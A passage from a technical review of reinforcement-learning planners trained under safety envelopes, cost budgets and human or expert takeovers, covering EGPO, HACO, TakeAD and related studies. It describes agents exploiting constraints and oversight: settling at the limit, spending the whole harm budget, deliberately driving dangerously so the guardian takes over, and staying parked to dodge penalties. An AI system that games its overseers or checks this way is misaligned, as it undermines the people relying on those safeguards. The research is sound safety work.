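| 1,500 | 38.7 m | 43.2 m | 0.20 |
| 1,866 | 43.2 m | 43.2 m | 0 |
| 2,500 | 50 m | 50 m | 0 |

With *k* = 2,500, the planner keeps a 50 m gap because its own reward is highest there, and the envelope is inactive. With *k* = 900, its reward is highest at 30 m, but the envelope stops it at 43.2 m. The multiplier is then 1 − 900/43.2² ≈ 0.52, which is the rate at which the planner's total cost rises per meter of added margin. Moving back to 44.2 m raises that cost from 64.03 to 64.56. The rule is the same in every row of the table, so the reward determines whether a planner stays clear of the envelope's limit or settles at it.

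An engineer who doesn't know the reward could tell the two planners apart by moving the limit. If the limit drops to 14 m, the planner with *k* = 900 closes to 30 m, while the one with *k* = 2,500 stays at 50 m.

Tightening the limit produces a longer gap in this example, but it also gives the planner more to gain from any loophole. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that tightening a constraint raises the minimum objective value by at least λ per unit, and relaxing it lowers that value by at most λ per unit. For *k* = 900, making the limit 10 m longer raises the minimum by 6.1, compared with the 5.2 estimated from the original multiplier, and the multiplier rises to 0.68.

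### Cost budgets

An override layer applies its rule at every time step. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning instead limits the total harm over an episode, in what is known as a constrained MDP. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, use a common form:

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to } V_c^\pi \le \xi$$

Here *V_r* is the expected return, *V_c* is the expected total of a separate cost signal, and ξ is the budget. A developer might set the cost at one per intervention and the budget at five interventions per 1,000 km.

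If a planner is allowed five interventions per 1,000 km, theory gives a strong reason to expect it to use all five. Suppose a cautious planner has an average return of 60 with one intervention per 1,000 km, and a reckless one has a return of 100 with 21. Using the reckless planner on a random fifth of drives gives an average return of 68 and exactly five interventions. Unless the best unrestricted policy already meets the limit, any policy that stays below the limit can increase its return by using a more reckless policy on a small share of drives.

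The argument works because mixing policies averages both their returns and their costs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the underlying geometry for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. It represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These representations form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the return is a linear function on it, so some optimal policy always sits at a corner. A cost budget cuts off part of this solid. If that part contains every unrestricted optimum, the best remaining policies lie on the cut.

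A common way to train under a budget is the Lagrangian method, which charges the policy λ for each unit of cost and adjusts the price as training goes on. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) gives the update as

$$\lambda \leftarrow \big[\lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d_0)\big]_+$$

where *J_C* is the recent cost, *d*₀ the budget and η a step size. When the cost exceeds the budget, the price rises. When the cost is below the budget, the price falls and the policy has less reason to be careful. The price settles only when the cost equals the budget or the price reaches zero, just as the KKT conditions require. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) builds the same tendency into its stopping rule, since its algorithm finishes once the average cost is within a set tolerance of the desired budget. A policy that is much safer than the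 budget requires does not pass that test.

Trained agents mostly use up the cost they are allowed. Tomilin and colleagues built six tasks in the engine of the first-person shooter Doom, where agents incur costs for things like standing on lava or hurting bystanders. The tasks are designed so that an agent can always avoid these costs. The table compares PPO, a standard algorithm that here ignores costs, with PPOPID, a version that uses a feedback controller to adjust the penalty on costs. The figures are from the easiest level after 500 million training steps, averaged over five seeds.

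| Task | Reward, ignoring cost | Cost | Reward, with a budget | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.68 | 109.30 | 8.99 | 49.79 |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.64 | 172.93 | 45.23 | 50.53 |
| Remedy Rush | 50.78 | 52.44 | 38.19 | 4.90 |
| Collateral Damage | 78.61 | 41.06 | 43.27 | 5.03 |
| Precipice Plunge | 243.42 | 475.62 | 231.53 | 43.91 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.67 | 14.28 | 26.51 | 5.25 |

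When there is a budget, costs cluster near 50 in three tasks and near 5 in the others, presumably because those were the budgets. When Tomilin and colleagues raised and lowered the budgets for another Lagrangian agent, its costs rose and fell with them, and tighter budgets led to lower rewards. This is better evidence than the clustering alone because it shows that the budget sets the level of harm.

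The exception is the hardest level of Armament Burden, where the agent collects weapons and incurs a cost for carrying too many. Four budgeted methods ended with costs between about 30 and 38. The agent that ignored costs reached 118 but earned less reward than PPOPID, 1.99 against 2.78. Incurring more cost apparently didn't increase reward on this level, so the budgeted agents had no reason to use the rest of their budgets.

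These agents play Doom, and their training method is designed to steer them toward the budget, so the results can't show that a driving planner would find a limit by itself. With a fixed penalty, by contrast, the agent can become safe by no longer doing its task. In Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones, raising the penalty per unit of cost from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the cost from about 50 to 0.03, but the reward also fell from about 95 to zero.

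A budget of zero often has the same result. With zero budgets on the easiest level, the Lagrangian agent earned almost no reward in five of the six tasks. It succeeded only in Precipice Plunge, where it learned to climb down a cave without any harmful falls. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports similar trouble in Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety Gymnasium. Earlier work in Safety Gym had allowed a cost of 25. The Lagrangian methods could not reach a reasonable reward when the limit was zero, which the paper attributes to unstable training. Developers therefore have a practical reason to allow some violations, and an agent trained with that allowance will tend to use it.

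A policy trained to meet a budget exactly will also overshoot it at times. According to *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), policies often violate the limit partway through plain Lagrangian training. The paper's feedback controller, used in PPOPID, damps these overshoots, which matters most when training runs on real hardware.

### When the envelope is wrong

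If the envelope were exactly right, a planner at 43.2 m would be as safe as one at 50 m, at least from the collisions the rule covers. But the envelope depends on assumptions about both cars and on sensor readings. The following table shows the RSS distance for the two planners in the invented case when one of these inputs changes and the others stay fixed.

| What is really true | Distance the car needs | Planner at 43.2 m | Planner at 50 m |
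|---|---|---|---|
| the leader can brake at 9 m/s², not 8 | 45.9 m | 2.7 m short | 4.1 m to spare |
| the leader is moving at 19 m/s, not 20 | 45.6 m | 2.4 m short | 4.4 m to spare |
| the follower reacts in 0.6 s, not 0.5 | 46.9 m | 3.7 m short | 3.1 m to spare |
| the follower brakes at 3.5 m/s², not 4 | 51.4 m | 8.2 m short | 1.4 m short |

A gap that is too short would lead to a crash in the rule's worst case, when the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, but not in ordinary traffic. The planner that keeps a 50 m gap still has enough room under three of the four errors, while the planner that keeps the minimum gap the rule allows doesn't have enough under any of them. The override layer doesn't help with any of these errors because it uses the same wrong numbers.

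A planner that searches many options for the fastest one the safety layer will accept can unintentionally favor options the layer accepts by mistake. Suppose it can merge into either of two gaps that are both 42 m long, which is slightly too short. The sensors overestimate one by 2 m and underestimate the other by 2 m. The layer rejects the gap that appears to be 40 m and accepts the one that appears to be 44 m, so the car takes the gap whose length was overestimated. If both gaps were 80 m long, the same errors would make no difference.

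### Goodhart's law

This is a form of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target". The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

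*Embedded Agency* describes four mechanisms, two of which apply to a planner operating at its limit. Regressional Goodhart occurs because the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting the highest score also selects for error, as in the merge. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. Among human drivers, few violations may indicate careful driving, since most people aren't trying to stay just within a formula's limit. But when a planner holds 43.3 m all day, a clean record is very weak evidence of how much margin it leaves.

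How strongly Goodhart's law applies to a fixed constraint depends on how the constraint's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure *M* as the goal *G* plus a discrepancy ξ. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If it has a power-law tail heavier than the goal's, the highest values of *M* go with lower values of *G*. Small errors in measured distance would probably belong to the first case. A perception system that occasionally mistakes a pale truck for open road is closer to the second, because the trajectory straight through the truck will look both the fastest and perfectly safe.

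Karwowski and colleagues measured how often Goodhart's law appears in reinforcement learning. They generated small grids, trees and random environments, drew a true reward and a series of increasingly distorted proxies, and optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. The decline is therefore common but not inevitable, though randomly generated rewards may poorly represent the ones engineers write. A driving planner could follow the same curve. Early training teaches it to steer and brake, which improves both progress and safety. After that, leaving less room to other vehicles may be the easiest way left to gain progress.

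### Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, described the same tendency for much more capable systems. In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky argues that the solution that maximizes a formal goal tends to lie at an extreme of the possible solutions, where it may no longer resemble what people had in mind. His example is an agent that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace because more water scores higher.

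He credits Stuart Russell with the observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push all the unconstrained ones to extremes. This can happen with an envelope that covers only the gap ahead. If the reward measures only progress, neither the reward nor the envelope favors braking gently or leaving room for the driver behind, and the planner's behavior on both may become extreme while it obeys the rule.

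Yudkowsky also argues that an agent that only aims for a good enough score can still produce extreme results if one stage of its reasoning ranks options and takes the top one. This is relevant to planners that learn by imitation. The network may propose twenty humanlike trajectories, but if a scoring step then picks the fastest one that passes the safety check, the car will drive closer to the limit than a typical human in the training data.

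Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI that reaches an undesirable optimum while optimizing a goal. Its programmers add a penalty that excludes this optimum. When the AI gains new options, it finds a new optimum very similar to the old one, changed only enough to avoid the penalty. In the article's example, an AI told to make people happy plans to give them heroin, then switches to cocaine when its programmers forbid heroin. The article notes that people do the same with laws, obeying the letter when that is easier than obeying the spirit.

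The car with *k* = 900 is an exact, harmless example of optimization against a fixed constraint. It prefers a gap of 30 m, but the rule blocks any gap below 43.2 m, so its best remaining choice is 43.2 m. More harmful cases require more freedom of movement. For example, a planner that can't follow closely might change lanes instead and cut into a space that the following-distance rule doesn't cover until the maneuver is over.

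Arbital lists preconditions for the problem, and the comparison with driving is weak where they don't hold. The system has to search for alternatives, and the domain has to be too rich for anyone to list every action similar to a forbidden one. In tic-tac-toe, banning the center square leaves no move that is nearly the same. Keeping a gap to one car is about that simple, but handling a busy junction is not. The article recommends permitting known good strategies over forbidding known bad ones. A strict safety check already does something close to this by rejecting every action it can't verify, so the remaining loopholes are in its model of traffic.

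In driving, it is ordinary to combine a reward for progress with a separate safety rule, and this can work tolerably because the rule covers a few well-understood quantities. A commenter on the article objects that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes a goal and excludes bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because such a design looks doomed. That may be right for a superintelligent system, but Yudkowsky considers edge instantiation much less severe for systems that aren't advanced.

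### What pulls a planner back from the limit

Driving rewards usually include terms other than progress, and some of them favor longer gaps. The multiplier gives the strength that such a term must exceed to move the planner off the limit. With *k* = 900, the term must add more than 0.52 to the reward for an extra meter of gap at 43.2 m.

Imitation is one such term. Suppose training adds a penalty of *w*(*g* − 60)² because the human drivers in the data kept a 60 m gap. The planner stops driving at the limit once *w* exceeds about 0.015, and at *w* = 0.05 it keeps a 53 m gap. If the humans kept only 30 m, the same term pulls the planner toward the limit, and at *w* = 0.05 the multiplier rises to 1.84. The base-case distance is more than two seconds of driving, and many people follow more closely, so imitation could easily pull the planner in the wrong direction.

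The comfort penalty for reaching the limit depends on how the override layer responds. If the layer makes an emergency stop, the penalty for harsh braking is a strong incentive to stay clear of the limit, but if it only adjusts the command by 0.1 m/s², the penalty is close to zero. A comfort penalty can even shorten the gap, because widening it may require braking that the planner would otherwise skip.

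Noise makes a planner keep a margin from the limit if crossing it is penalized. If the gap fluctuates around its average with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the penalty is 20 times the fraction of time spent below 43.2 m, the best average gap is about 45.5 m. With a standard deviation of 2 m, it is about 47.1 m. The noise has to be present in training, however, because a planner trained with perfect sensors gains nothing by keeping the extra distance.

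Engineers can also reshape the limit itself with a barrier function. One kind adds a cost that grows without bound near the edge, such as −μ log(*g* − 43.2). With μ = 1 the best gap becomes 45.0 m, and with μ = 0.1 it is 43.4 m, so the size of the margin is really the engineer's choice of μ. A control barrier function instead limits how fast the car may approach the edge. For a slack of *h* = *g* − 43.2, it requires

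$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

With α = 0.2 per second, the car may approach the limit at up to 2 m/s when it has 10 m of slack, but only at up to 0.2 m/s when it has 1 m. This prevents the sudden corrections that come from reaching the limit too fast. It doesn't create a lasting margin, because a planner that always approaches at the maximum allowed speed reduces 10 m of slack to 0.5 m in 15 seconds.

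Optimizing less thoroughly also helps. Karwowski and colleagues treat stronger regularization, which keeps a policy from committing fully to the highest-scoring actions, as weaker optimization pressure. They also derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the drop in true reward but sacrifices some performance. The rule requires a bound on how far the proxy is from the true reward, and there is no agreed way to measure that distance for a planner on public roads.

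## Training experiments with expert takeovers and takeover penalties

In most driving experiments with takeover penalties, the override is an expert driver, either a person or a second trained policy, who takes the controls when the planner drives badly. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2019) used a very simple reward, the distance the car drove before its safety driver took over. A takeover works as a penalty in this design because the planner loses any reward it could have earned afterwards, so nobody has to choose the penalty's size.

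Later designs let the drive continue after a takeover because the expert's rescue is useful training data. However, the planner can then keep collecting reward while the expert drives.

### Provoking the expert to take over

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, ran into this problem and proposed a remedy. Their method, EGPO, pairs the learning planner with a guardian, which consists of an expert policy 𝓔 and a switch. The switch compares each proposal with what the expert would probably do:

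$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{prop}} & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(a_{\text{prop}} \mid s) \ge \eta \\ a_{\text{expert}} \sim \mathcal{E}(\cdot \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here 𝓔(*a* | *s*) is how likely the expert is to choose action *a* in state *s*, and η is a threshold. The switch measures disagreement with the expert rather than danger, so it can reject a harmless swerve on an empty road because the expert would never make one.

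Disagreement still gives some protection. Suppose the expert picks an unsafe action with probability at most ε. Every action that the switch accepts has a likelihood of at least η, so the unsafe ones among them can fill at most ε/η of the action space. Peng and colleagues use this to bound the expected discounted number of failures during training:

$$\hat V \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K'_\eta\right)$$

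where *K′*_η is the size of the largest set of actions that the switch accepts in any state. The bound covers the planner and guardian together. It puts no limit on what the planner would do alone.

Peng and colleagues found that, with no further incentive, the planner takes dangerous actions all the time so that the expert does the driving. They describe this as deceiving the guardian, but it can happen without the planner having a model of the expert. In the test scenes, the expert's return averaged 392 and the fully trained planner's 388. If the switch rejects every proposal, the planner gets the expert's return, so the reward alone gives it no incentive to learn to drive.

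EGPO therefore limits how often the expert may step in:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat c_t\Big] \le C$$

The signal ĉ_t is 1 at every step on which the expert has control and 0 otherwise, so a long takeover adds a larger penalty than a short one. Training limits interventions with a budget of the kind described in the previous section. A second critic estimates how many interventions will follow each action, and the planner receives a penalty of λ for each. This penalizes actions that lead toward a takeover before the takeover happens.

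The price follows a PID controller, a standard feedback rule with three terms:

$$\lambda \leftarrow K_p\,\delta + K_i \int \delta\, di + K_d\,\frac{d\delta}{di}$$

where δ is the average number of interventions per episode minus *C*, *i* counts training iterations and the *K*s are weights. Suppose the limit is 10 and the count falls from 30 to 20 to 12, which makes the excess 20, then 10, then 2. A price based only on the accumulated excess is still rising at that point, because 32 is more than 30, although the planner has almost reached the limit. The last term lowers the price because the excess is shrinking quickly.

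Peng and colleagues tested EGPO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates roads, traffic and obstacles automatically. The planner controlled acceleration, braking and steering. It earned reward for moving toward its destination and 20 points for arriving. Each collision added 1 to a separate cost. Training used 100 scenes and about 200,000 steps, equivalent to 11 hours of driving, with five random seeds. The planner then drove 50 new scenes without the guardian.

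| Version of EGPO | Test return | Test cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 388 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| no limit on interventions | 38 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| distance rule decides when the expert steps in | 339 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| no PID controller for the price | 339 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| no extra preference for the expert's actions | 378 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| no reward from the environment | 380 | 0.43 | 0.79 |

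Without the limit on interventions, the planner drove straight toward the edge of the road and never reached a destination. This is unusually clear evidence of reliance on the expert, since the same behavior had kept the expert in control during training. The full method nearly matched the expert's success rate of 0.86 in test drives.

The last row suggests that the planner can learn most of what it needs from takeovers, because removing the ordinary reward lowered success by only 0.06. This result can't be credited to the takeover limit alone. EGPO also raises the estimated value of the expert's actions and lowers that of the planner's in states where the expert stepped in, and this term was still active.

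The threshold η involves a trade-off similar to that of a strict safety filter. Performance fell as η rose above 0.05 because the expert left the planner less freedom to explore. At η = 1 the expert does all the driving, so the limit on takeovers is impossible to meet, and the penalty grows until it damages training. When Peng and colleagues used weaker experts, with success rates of 60% and 30%, training became more dangerous and the resulting planners earned less reward.

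### Human takeovers without a reward

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replaced the expert policy with a person at a steering wheel. Their method, HACO, uses no reward from the environment. It learns from when the person takes over and what the person does next.

HACO stores both the proposed action and the human's action. It learns a proxy value *Q*, which stands in for the missing reward, by minimizing

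$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - Q(s,a_{\text{exec}})\big)^2 + I\,\big(Q(s,a_{\text{prop}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{human}})\big)\Big]$$

where *I* is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The second term pushes the human's action up and the planner's rejected action down. The first term spreads these values to earlier states, since *y* is the discounted value of the next state, plus a bonus for keeping the policy varied.

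With only this objective, takeovers are where high values come from, and the first term passes those values back to the actions that led there. HACO therefore also learns an intervention value, *Q*^int, which adds up the expected future cost of takeovers, and the planner maximizes *Q* − *Q*^int plus the same bonus. The cost of one takeover depends on the angle between the two actions:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{prop}} \cdot a_{\text{human}}}{\lVert a_{\text{prop}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{human}}\rVert}$$

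Suppose an action is a pair of numbers for steering and throttle, with negative throttle for braking. If the planner proposes full throttle, (0, 1), and the human brakes fully, (0, −1), the penalty is 2, the maximum. If the planner instead proposes gentle braking, (0, −0.1), the penalty is zero because both actions point in the same direction, so a planner can't learn to brake harder from this penalty. A penalty based on the squared distance between the actions would be 0.81 for the same error.

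HACO applies the cost only at the first step of a takeover, on the grounds that the action at that step triggered it. A 30-step takeover therefore adds a cost of at most 2, whereas EGPO would count 30 interventions.

Li and colleagues trained HACO in 50 MetaDrive scenes and tested it in 50 others, again without anyone supervising the tests. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the human drove for 8,316 of those steps. The planner averaged a test success rate of 0.83 over three runs. The best conventional reinforcement learning baseline reached 0.82 but needed a million steps. It caused about 2,800 collisions and other safety violations during training, compared with about 30 for HACO.

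They then tested the method with parts removed. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) repeated these tests in *HAIM-DRL* with a method that keeps HACO's takeover penalty and adds a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car.

| Version | HACO return | HACO success | HAIM-DRL return | HAIM-DRL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 349 | 0.83 | 354 | 0.85 |
| no cost for takeovers | 85 | 0.00 | 82 | 0.02 |
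| constant cost of 1 per takeover | 23 | 0.00 | 25 | 0.02 |
| fewer, longer takeovers | 220 | 0.397 | 219 | 0.397 |

Without a takeover penalty, both planners drove toward the road boundary, as EGPO's had done. HACO's value update works like Virtual Sarsa, which in theory ignores the override and so gives the planner no incentive to provoke one. But that result assumes that the learner eventually gets data on what happens when no one steps in. A competent human almost always steps in at the edge of the road, so the recorded data contain many good recoveries from there and hardly any crashes. The planner's network probably generalizes from the recoveries.

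Because the human drivers' time was limited, both teams ran each of these reduced versions only once. The difference between 0.83 and zero is too large to be ordinary noise, but 0.397 could have been very different with another driver. The two sets of results are remarkably close for separate experiments with different drivers, and one success rate is identical to three decimal places. HAIM-DRL builds directly on HACO and uses the same simulator, so the second set adds less independent support than a fresh replication would.

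### Delayed blame and the car that stayed put

The constant penalty produced a very different failure. In HACO's test drives, the car never left its starting point, and Huang and colleagues report the same for HAIM-DRL.

Li and colleagues attribute this to human reaction time. For example, a planner may steer toward a row of cones, and the human may take over six steps later, just as the planner has begun to steer away. A constant takeover penalty assigns 1 to steering away, which was the right action. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the original mistake receives a penalty of only 0.94, slightly less than the correction.

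The cosine cost avoids this unfair penalty because the planner and the human are both steering away, so the cost is close to zero. But the mistake six steps earlier also gets almost no penalty. The planner therefore learns little from this takeover through the cost, and anything else it learns has to come from the proxy value.

If the planner is penalized for good and bad actions alike, it can reduce the penalty only by getting into fewer situations where a human might step in. Suppose each takeover carries a penalty of 1 and an untrained planner needs one every 50 m on a 400 m route. Driving the route then brings a total penalty of 8. If the planner stays parked instead, it gets no penalty until the human loses patience and drives the car away, and then only 1, however long the human keeps the wheel. HACO has no reward for progress to outweigh the difference. A better planner might finish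 the route with no takeovers, but a parked planner gets no practice, so it never improves enough to do this.

A takeover penalty can teach a planner to drive well or to stay parked, depending on what else the training rewards and how well the planner drives when the penalties begin. EGPO's reward for progress discourages staying parked, as does starting with a planner that already drives well. But if the penalty per takeover is high enough, the planner may still learn to stay parked.

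Collision counts can make a stationary car look safer than one that drives. In HACO, the stationary car had an average cost of 0.42 per test drive, presumably because other vehicles ran into it, while the full method had 0.79. A count of interventions could mislead in the same way.

Milder forms of the same behavior are harder to diagnose, because a planner can drive cautiously without a takeover penalty having taught it to keep a margin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that HACO's planner drives conservatively compared with the reinforcement learning baselines and often yields at intersections. They attribute this to the demonstrations rather than the penalty, because humans usually rescue a car by slowing it down and the planner copies them. Imitation alone can produce slow driving. In the EGPO experiments, a planner trained only to copy the expert's recordings averaged 15 km/h, had the fewest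 collisions of any method and reached its destination in 57% of drives, while EGPO's planner averaged 28 km/h.

HAIM-DRL's extra cost is meant to limit how this caution affects other road users. It predicts how the following cars will respond to the planner's action and penalizes changes in their average speed. In one drive that Huang and colleagues selected, HACO's car came to a complete stop three times, while HAIM-DRL's stopped once, at a roundabout. Removing the extra cost left the success rate at 0.85, so the cost seems to affect driving style more than safety.

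### Learning from takeovers without charging for them

A takeover also provides an example of what the planner should have done, and a developer can train the planner on it without a takeover penalty. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this in a racing simulator. They trained a separate safety policy to predict when the planner's steering would differ too much from that of a rule-based reference driver. When the policy predicted a large difference, the reference driver took over, and only those states went into the new training data. Their method, SafeDAgger, extends DAgger, which collects expert answers in the states that the learner itself reaches and retrains the learner on them.

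A planner trained by pure imitation doesn't maximize a return, so it gains nothing from the expert's good driving after a takeover. It therefore has no incentive to provoke or avoid takeovers, and a takeover limit like EGPO's has no such incentive to correct. The HACO experiments included two such baselines, which imitated the human's interventions. The one that gave extra weight to the takeover samples reached a success rate of 0.64, and the other reached 0.04. Each ran only once, so the exact rates are uncertain, but 0.64 is far above the zero that HACO scored without a takeover cost. The penalty appears necessary when the planner maximizes a value that includes the expert's driving, but not when it only imitates the expert.

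Recent work mostly uses imitation learning and starts from planners that can already drive. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) first trained a camera-based planner on recorded driving, then let it drive in the CARLA simulator while a rule-based expert, PDM-Lite, ran in the background. PDM-Lite reads the exact positions of all road users from the simulator. It took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering command differed from the planner's by more than 0.2.

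Liu and colleagues used each takeover twice. The planner first imitated the expert's actions, then trained on preferences, with the expert's action as the better choice and its own most likely action as the worse one. The preference loss for one sample is essentially

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_{\text{expert}} \mid s) - \beta \log \pi(a_{\text{prop}} \mid s) - m\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, β sets the scale and *m* is a required margin between the two options. The loss compares two actions in the same state. It makes the planner less likely to repeat its proposal there, but puts no charge on the earlier decisions that brought the car into that state. A takeover cost with a value function, as in EGPO and HACO, does reach those decisions.

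On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult CARLA routes, the planner's success rate, the share of routes it completed on time without violations, rose from 25% to 41%. Its driving score, which combines route completion with infractions, rose from 61.8 to 71.4. The gains leveled off after four rounds of collecting takeovers and retraining. In a comparison of the two steps, imitation alone brought the success rate to 30%, preferences alone to 33%, and both together to 35%.

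TakeAD does not penalize takeovers, yet its car also tended to remain stationary after stopping. Liu and colleagues describe this as common in imitation learning and added a rule that applies the throttle for one second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Before post-training, the rule cut the share of routes that ran out of time from 29% to 14%, although the infraction score got worse. A car can therefore remain stationary for reasons other than a takeover penalty. In HACO, the penalty is probably the cause because only its form had changed.

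### When the expert takes over

An expert's correction is only useful if it would have prevented the crash. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) tested this for PDM-Lite, the expert in TakeAD. They let a pretrained planner drive until it crashed, then simulated the expert's plan from the moments before each crash. In roughly 30% of these samples, the car was still on course for a collision.

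PDM-Lite follows a fixed route and responds to most predicted collisions by braking fully. If the car is already too close, braking doesn't help, though a swerve might. A planner that imitates PDM-Lite in these cases learns an ineffective response. A rule-based override that makes an emergency stop too late raises the same concern.

Zhong and colleagues expanded the expert's options to include shifting its path sideways and, inside junctions where stopping would leave it in the way, slowing to a quarter or half of its current speed. They changed when the expert takes over, too. The planner keeps control as long as emergency braking on its planned path would still prevent the crash. The expert normally takes over once braking is no longer enough but another maneuver would be, close to what they call the point of no return. Earlier takeovers would keep the planner out of the risky states it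 needs to learn about, but if the expert waits longer, it has nothing useful left to demonstrate. They also hid from the expert any road user that the planner's cameras couldn't see, because the planner couldn't learn to react to it.

The success rate rose from 67.3% to 73.5% on Bench2Drive, and from 55% to 66% on the unfamiliar hazards of Fail2Drive. Much of the gain depended on including the two seconds before each takeover in training. When Zhong and colleagues trained only on what the expert did afterwards, success on Bench2Drive was 68.0%. Training only on the expert's actions after a takeover teaches the planner to recover, but teaches it little about how to avoid needing a takeover. Standard DAgger with PDM-Lite scored 66.7%, no better than the planner before post-training, even though PDM-Lite drives better than the modified expert. That comparison changed both the expert and the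 takeover rule, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

The point of no return is an estimate, because the simulation assumes that other road users don't react to the car and tries only a limited set of maneuvers. The method also doesn't require a safety margin. In the runs with the new takeover rule, a planner that follows closely but could still brake in time keeps control, so its close following isn't corrected.

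Zhong and colleagues compare their method with TakeVLA, another 2026 method, which also keeps the moments before a takeover but labels them with a verbal warning such as "decelerate". TakeVLA then refines the planner with reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes. Its success rate on Bench2Drive, 73.7%, is practically the same as theirs. Specific trajectories might still be more useful than warnings, but these results don't show whether they are.

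### From expert drivers to fixed rules

The RSS layer in the base case always intervenes at 43.2 m, whereas a human expert might take over at 30 m on one approach and 50 m on the next. A planner penalized for human takeovers therefore faces an uncertain limit, which encourages it to keep a longer gap, as noise did in the invented car-following case. A fixed formula removes that uncertainty, so a planner trained under one could settle closer to the limit than HACO's results would suggest.

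Replacing the human expert with formulas also removes human reaction time, which caused most of the delay that made the constant penalty so harmful. A layer that checks every proposal penalizes the planner for that proposal, not for what it is doing half a second later. The penalty can still fall on the wrong action if the real mistake was approaching too fast several seconds earlier, and the planner still has an incentive to stay parked.

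In the version of EGPO closest to a formal envelope, the expert took over whenever the car got too near another vehicle or the road's edge. This version had a success rate of 0.57, compared with 0.85 when the switch was based on the expert's judgment. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that simple rules can't cover every dangerous situation. The result doesn't show that a well-designed envelope would be worse for training than an expert, because this version used one crude distance rule and the expert policy still drove after each takeover.

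Most of these studies tested the planner without its expert, so they don't measure how well it would drive with an override that stays on. The planner that headed for the road's edge scored zero when tested alone, but with its expert present it might have completed nearly as many routes as the expert. SafeDAgger is an exception, since Zhang and Cho designed its safety policy to hand over control after training too. The main results of EGPO and HACO count collisions and completed routes but don't measure how much distance the planners kept from other cars.

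Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, train a planner for highway lane changes under a teacher policy from a simpler task. They warn that frequent intervention can make a planner too dependent on the outside controller. The teacher steps in when a safety cost exceeds a threshold, which adapts to how safely the planner has driven recently, so the teacher intervenes less as the planner improves. When the teacher acts, training weights its actions according to how likely each policy was to choose them. This partly addresses the problem of recording executed actions that the planner didn't propose.

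The safety cost depends on the time headway, which is the gap *d* divided by the car's own speed *v*:

$$c = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{T_{\text{safe}}\, v}\right)$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The planner pays for being too close, whether or not the teacher steps in. With *T*_safe set to 2 s, a car at 20 m/s pays 0.25 at a gap of 30 m, and nothing at 40 m or 80 m. Unlike RSS, the formula takes no account of the other car's speed. Behind a stationary car, RSS would require 68 m in the base case, while this cost is already zero at 40 m.

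Compared with a standard planner trained under a cost limit, the method cut the crash ratio by 75% and raised average speed by 6.9%. The planner evidently did not become safer by slowing down, as HACO's may have. But the cost falls to zero at *T*_safe, so it does not encourage the planner to leave more room than that.

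## Training experiments with a rule-based filter switched on

Experiments with a rule-based filter are easier to control than those with a human expert, because the filter responds the same way in every run and researchers can switch it off afterwards. Most researchers compare a planner trained with the filter on to one trained without it, which shows whether the filter helps learning. They must also run the filter-trained planner with the filter off to find out whether it relies on the filter. Few do this, and the clearest example is an experiment with a drone.

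### A drone tested with and without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a controller for a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, to fly a figure eight in simulation. They used PPO with five random seeds, and the network set the thrust of the four rotors 50 times a second. The limits on the drone's position were 5% tighter than the figure eight, so a perfect lap would have violated them. The reward therefore favored flying outside these limits, much as a reward for progress pulls a driving planner toward a 30 m gap.

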